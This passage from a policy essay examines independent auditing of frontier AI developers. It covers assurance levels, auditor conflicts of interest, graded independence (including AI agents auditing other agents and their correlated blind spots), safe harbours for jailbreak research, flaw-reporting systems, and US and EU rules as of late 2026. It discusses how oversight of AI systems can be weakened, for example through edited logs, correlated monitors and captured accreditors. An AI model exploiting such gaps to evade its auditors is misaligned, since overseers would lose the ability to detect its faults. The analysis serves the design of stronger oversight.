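Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how much an audit's conclusions depend on trusting the company. At level 1, which corresponds to the best practice of early 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

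The levels would help readers who now see only "third-party tested". A clean report at level 2 should be stronger evidence than one at level 1, because the company had fewer chances to mislead the auditor. But two teams could do level 2 audits of the same company and find very different flaws, as testers did on the university network. Someone would still have to measure the detection probability *s* separately, perhaps with planted flaws.

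For conflicts of interest, Brundage and colleagues propose:

- compulsory disclosure of financial relationships
- standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor
- a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and auditing, in either direction

Standard terms could make it much harder to commission three tests and publish only the best. The cooling-off period addresses Bak-Coleman's complaints about METR staff with recent or prospective jobs at AI companies. But it also reduces *s*, because it excludes people who have just left a frontier developer, and they are often the ones who know where to look.

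The proposal is much less definite about payment than the clearinghouse memo. Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to payment by the audited company "urgently explored" but do not make the rest of their plan depend on them, so a developer could follow most of the plan and still choose and pay its own auditor.

To keep such auditors honest, the proposal includes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the board that Congress created after Enron to inspect accounting firms. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Several signatories work for organisations that might do these audits, including AVERI, METR, Apollo and Transluce. These organisations would gain work if governments adopted the proposal, though they would also have to submit to the inspections.

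### AEF-1

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluations, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. An evaluator can adopt it in its next contract, without waiting for a new institution. A small evaluator can also cite it when a developer asks for control over the conclusions, which is easier than refusing on its own.

The standard should mainly raise *r*. It may also help a reader estimate *c*, if the evaluator has to explain what access it lacked. A developer can still choose an evaluator outside the Forum, and if it refuses the conditions, it loses only the evaluators who insist on them.

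AEF-1's ability to catch conflicts of interest also depends on the questions in its checklist, which missed the job talks that Bak-Coleman described. A question about job talks and employment in the previous four years would easily fix this, though it would not reduce the influence that companies have through future access. The Forum's September letter goes further on some points, such as secure funding, but it is not binding either.

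### Grading independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, object to calling an auditor simply independent or not. Their protocol for auditing AI agents, including audits in which another AI agent does some of the checking, grades three things from 0 to 3. The table gives two of these scales, for who controls the auditor and who could have altered the evidence.

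| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Whose tampering the evidence would survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The people responsible for the system review it themselves | Nobody's: it is the agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | The agent's, but not that of the company holding the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | Anyone's, once an outside witness has recorded a fingerprint of the logs |
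| 3 | Another party appoints and pays the auditor, which has enforceable access | Anyone's, even before that point, because secure hardware vouches for each record as it is made |

The remaining grade covers the substrate, Ghanem and Al-Bander's term for the components an AI system depends on, such as its underlying model, tools and safeguards. An AI auditor built on the same model as its target gets a low grade because the two are likely to fail together. A human who repeats an important check gets the highest grade.

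If the target and the auditor each miss a fault with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, both miss it with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.2, this is 4% if the misses are independent, 12% if ρ = 0.5, and 20% if they always coincide, in which case the auditor adds nothing. Hiring more auditors of the same kind helps surprisingly little. A group of *n* auditors is worth

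n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, ten auditors are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried only about two independent votes. By this formula, that implies a correlation of roughly 0.44, even though most of the judges came from different families.

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades for control, substrate and evidence. A clearinghouse might appoint human auditors with a legal right of access but give them only logs that the developer could have edited. Its audit would score 3 for control, 3 for substrate and 1 for evidence, for an overall grade of 1. An in-house team of humans working from the same logs would also get 1. The overall grade correctly reflects that changing who pays does not protect the evidence. But the two audits are not equally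 trustworthy, so readers should see all three grades.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also model a conventional internal audit that uses a human team, a second AI agent and the provider's logs. The modelled audit finds 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see, and none in half the classes of fault. The 5.9% depends on the assumptions that the human team reports a fault 60% of the time and that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the target. Because the figure comes from a model and not from real audits, the ranking of set-ups is more informative than the number.

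Tamper-proof evidence can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a project that took digital fingerprints of 3,413 public web addresses but had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of the page. A fingerprint of part of a page can be genuine and still mislead someone who thinks it covers the whole page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state whether the software finished reading, what the record was drawn from and what it left out, much as CHECK reports must list exclusions.

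Grading could raise *r* and *s*, but only if customers demanded high grades and developers responded. It would not change *c*, because an auditor can get a 3 on every scale while asking the wrong questions, a result Ghanem and Al-Bander call "well-attested irrelevance".

### Researchers whom nobody hired

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith. The researcher has no client who could narrow the scope or hold back the report. Security researchers often have such protection from companies and under US Justice Department policies.

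Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that none of the seven leading AI developers it reviewed gave outside researchers comprehensive protection in early 2025. The developers' terms forbade people to jailbreak models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, even to study threats to national security, and some companies suspended researchers who reported flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed a letter asking for a safe harbour.

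The loss from such terms can be large even if each researcher is unlikely to find anything. If 200 people study a model independently and each has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If the threat of a ban deters half of them, the chance falls to 63%.

Safe harbours would raise *c* and *r* for products that the public can already use. They wouldn't help with models that a company uses only internally, and they don't pay anyone to do dull but necessary tests. Some developers also fear that attackers would pose as researchers. Brundage and colleagues would protect only people who follow established best practices, and they want anyone who causes harm to remain liable. These limits seem sensible if the conditions are clear in advance, because a vague requirement to act "responsibly" would leave researchers unsure whether a company would ban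 them.

Researchers who find a flaw also need somewhere to report it. In FLARE-AI, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three let people report anonymously, and eight shared or coordinated reports with other organisations. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may have to report it to each company separately, and Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know some of the channels existed.

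FLARE-AI is their attempt to fix this with one form. The researcher fills in at least six fields and can then send the same report to several developers, coordinators such as CERT, and public incident databases. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design. Sending the report to several places should raise *r*, because other organisations will have it even if a developer ignores it. But the form doesn't oblige anyone to fix the flaw or protect a researcher whose account the developer closes in response.

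### What the law required at the end of 2026

| | Is outside testing compulsory? | Who chooses the tester? | What must the developer publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's code of practice | For companies that sign, with exceptions | Developer | Summaries of its safety framework and model reports, where needed to manage risk |
| California's SB 53 | No | Developer, if it uses one | Its safety framework, and how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments |
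| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | No | Developer, if it uses one | Much the same as in California |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to do adversarial testing, but lets them do it themselves. The code of practice is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified outside evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. They may skip this if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they search and find no qualified evaluator. According to Fortune (2026), the code also calls for developers to give outside evaluators free access to these models.

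California's law, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also report how involved outside evaluators were. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. The law forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a developer that redacts its documents must explain why. These rules may raise *r* for outside tests that take place, but they do not ensure that any do. California is still working out how to apply the law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that its choices will matter well beyond the state.

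New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, but it also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The department already supervises banks, so its staff will know what a regulator can ask for.

The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord, which calls for an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check whether a developer's controls work. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no regulatory requirements and that President Trump called it morally binding. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors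 have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore keep this commitment just by signing a contract by 31 December.

The accord also leaves the choice of auditor to the company. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from rules favouring accredited firms like hers. She is still right about the gap, because the accord would allow Anthropic to name Accenture as its auditor.

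*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, that would go further by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models. The government could block dangerous models. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a developer that kept testers waiting would delay its own launch. None of the proposals had become law by early December.

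### Objections

Critics of compulsory testing can point to a shortage of testers. If each of the six companies in the accord wanted a team as large as METR's six-person team at Anthropic, they would need 36 people, one more than METR's entire staff. A rushed expansion would bring in weak testers, and the British experience with penetration tests suggests that many buyers would not notice. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered accreditation, so that a firm could qualify in one specialty first, and letting groups of firms share an audit. The clearinghouse would use its fees to support new firms. Both approaches take years, which is a good reason to start compulsory testing with the largest developers rather than delay it altogether.

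Developers also worry about security. A model's weights are the numbers that define it, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. But most red-team tests don't require the tester to take the weights away. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. This protects secrets but lowers *s* somewhat, because the people who see the material can't discuss it freely with their colleagues.

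Capture is harder to answer, because an accreditor decides who may audit, and developers who control it don't need to influence any single auditor. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If the same six companies wrote the standards and hired the auditors, an audit could meet every standard and reveal very little. Direct government control risks partisan influence. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have increased this risk by weakening the independence of federal agencies. A mixed body is probably safer than either, especially if it publishes how often each auditor reports serious findings and how often it fails an inspection. Outsiders could then notice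 if strict auditors kept losing their accreditation.

Standards could also preserve weak methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. If a law names particular tests, developers will prepare for those tests and auditors will have little reason to invent better ones. The center's companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, cites a 2021 New York City law as an example of bad drafting. The law required audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

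Fathom would have the government specify outcomes and let verifiers choose the methods. This moves the difficulty to deciding whether a system has achieved those outcomes. Tech Policy Press's plan keeps a list of approved methods but allows changes to it. The plan would be more useful if it also reserved part of every audit, perhaps a fifth of the time, for attacks that are not on the list. If those attacks repeatedly exposed serious flaws that the approved ones missed, the accreditor would know which methods to replace.
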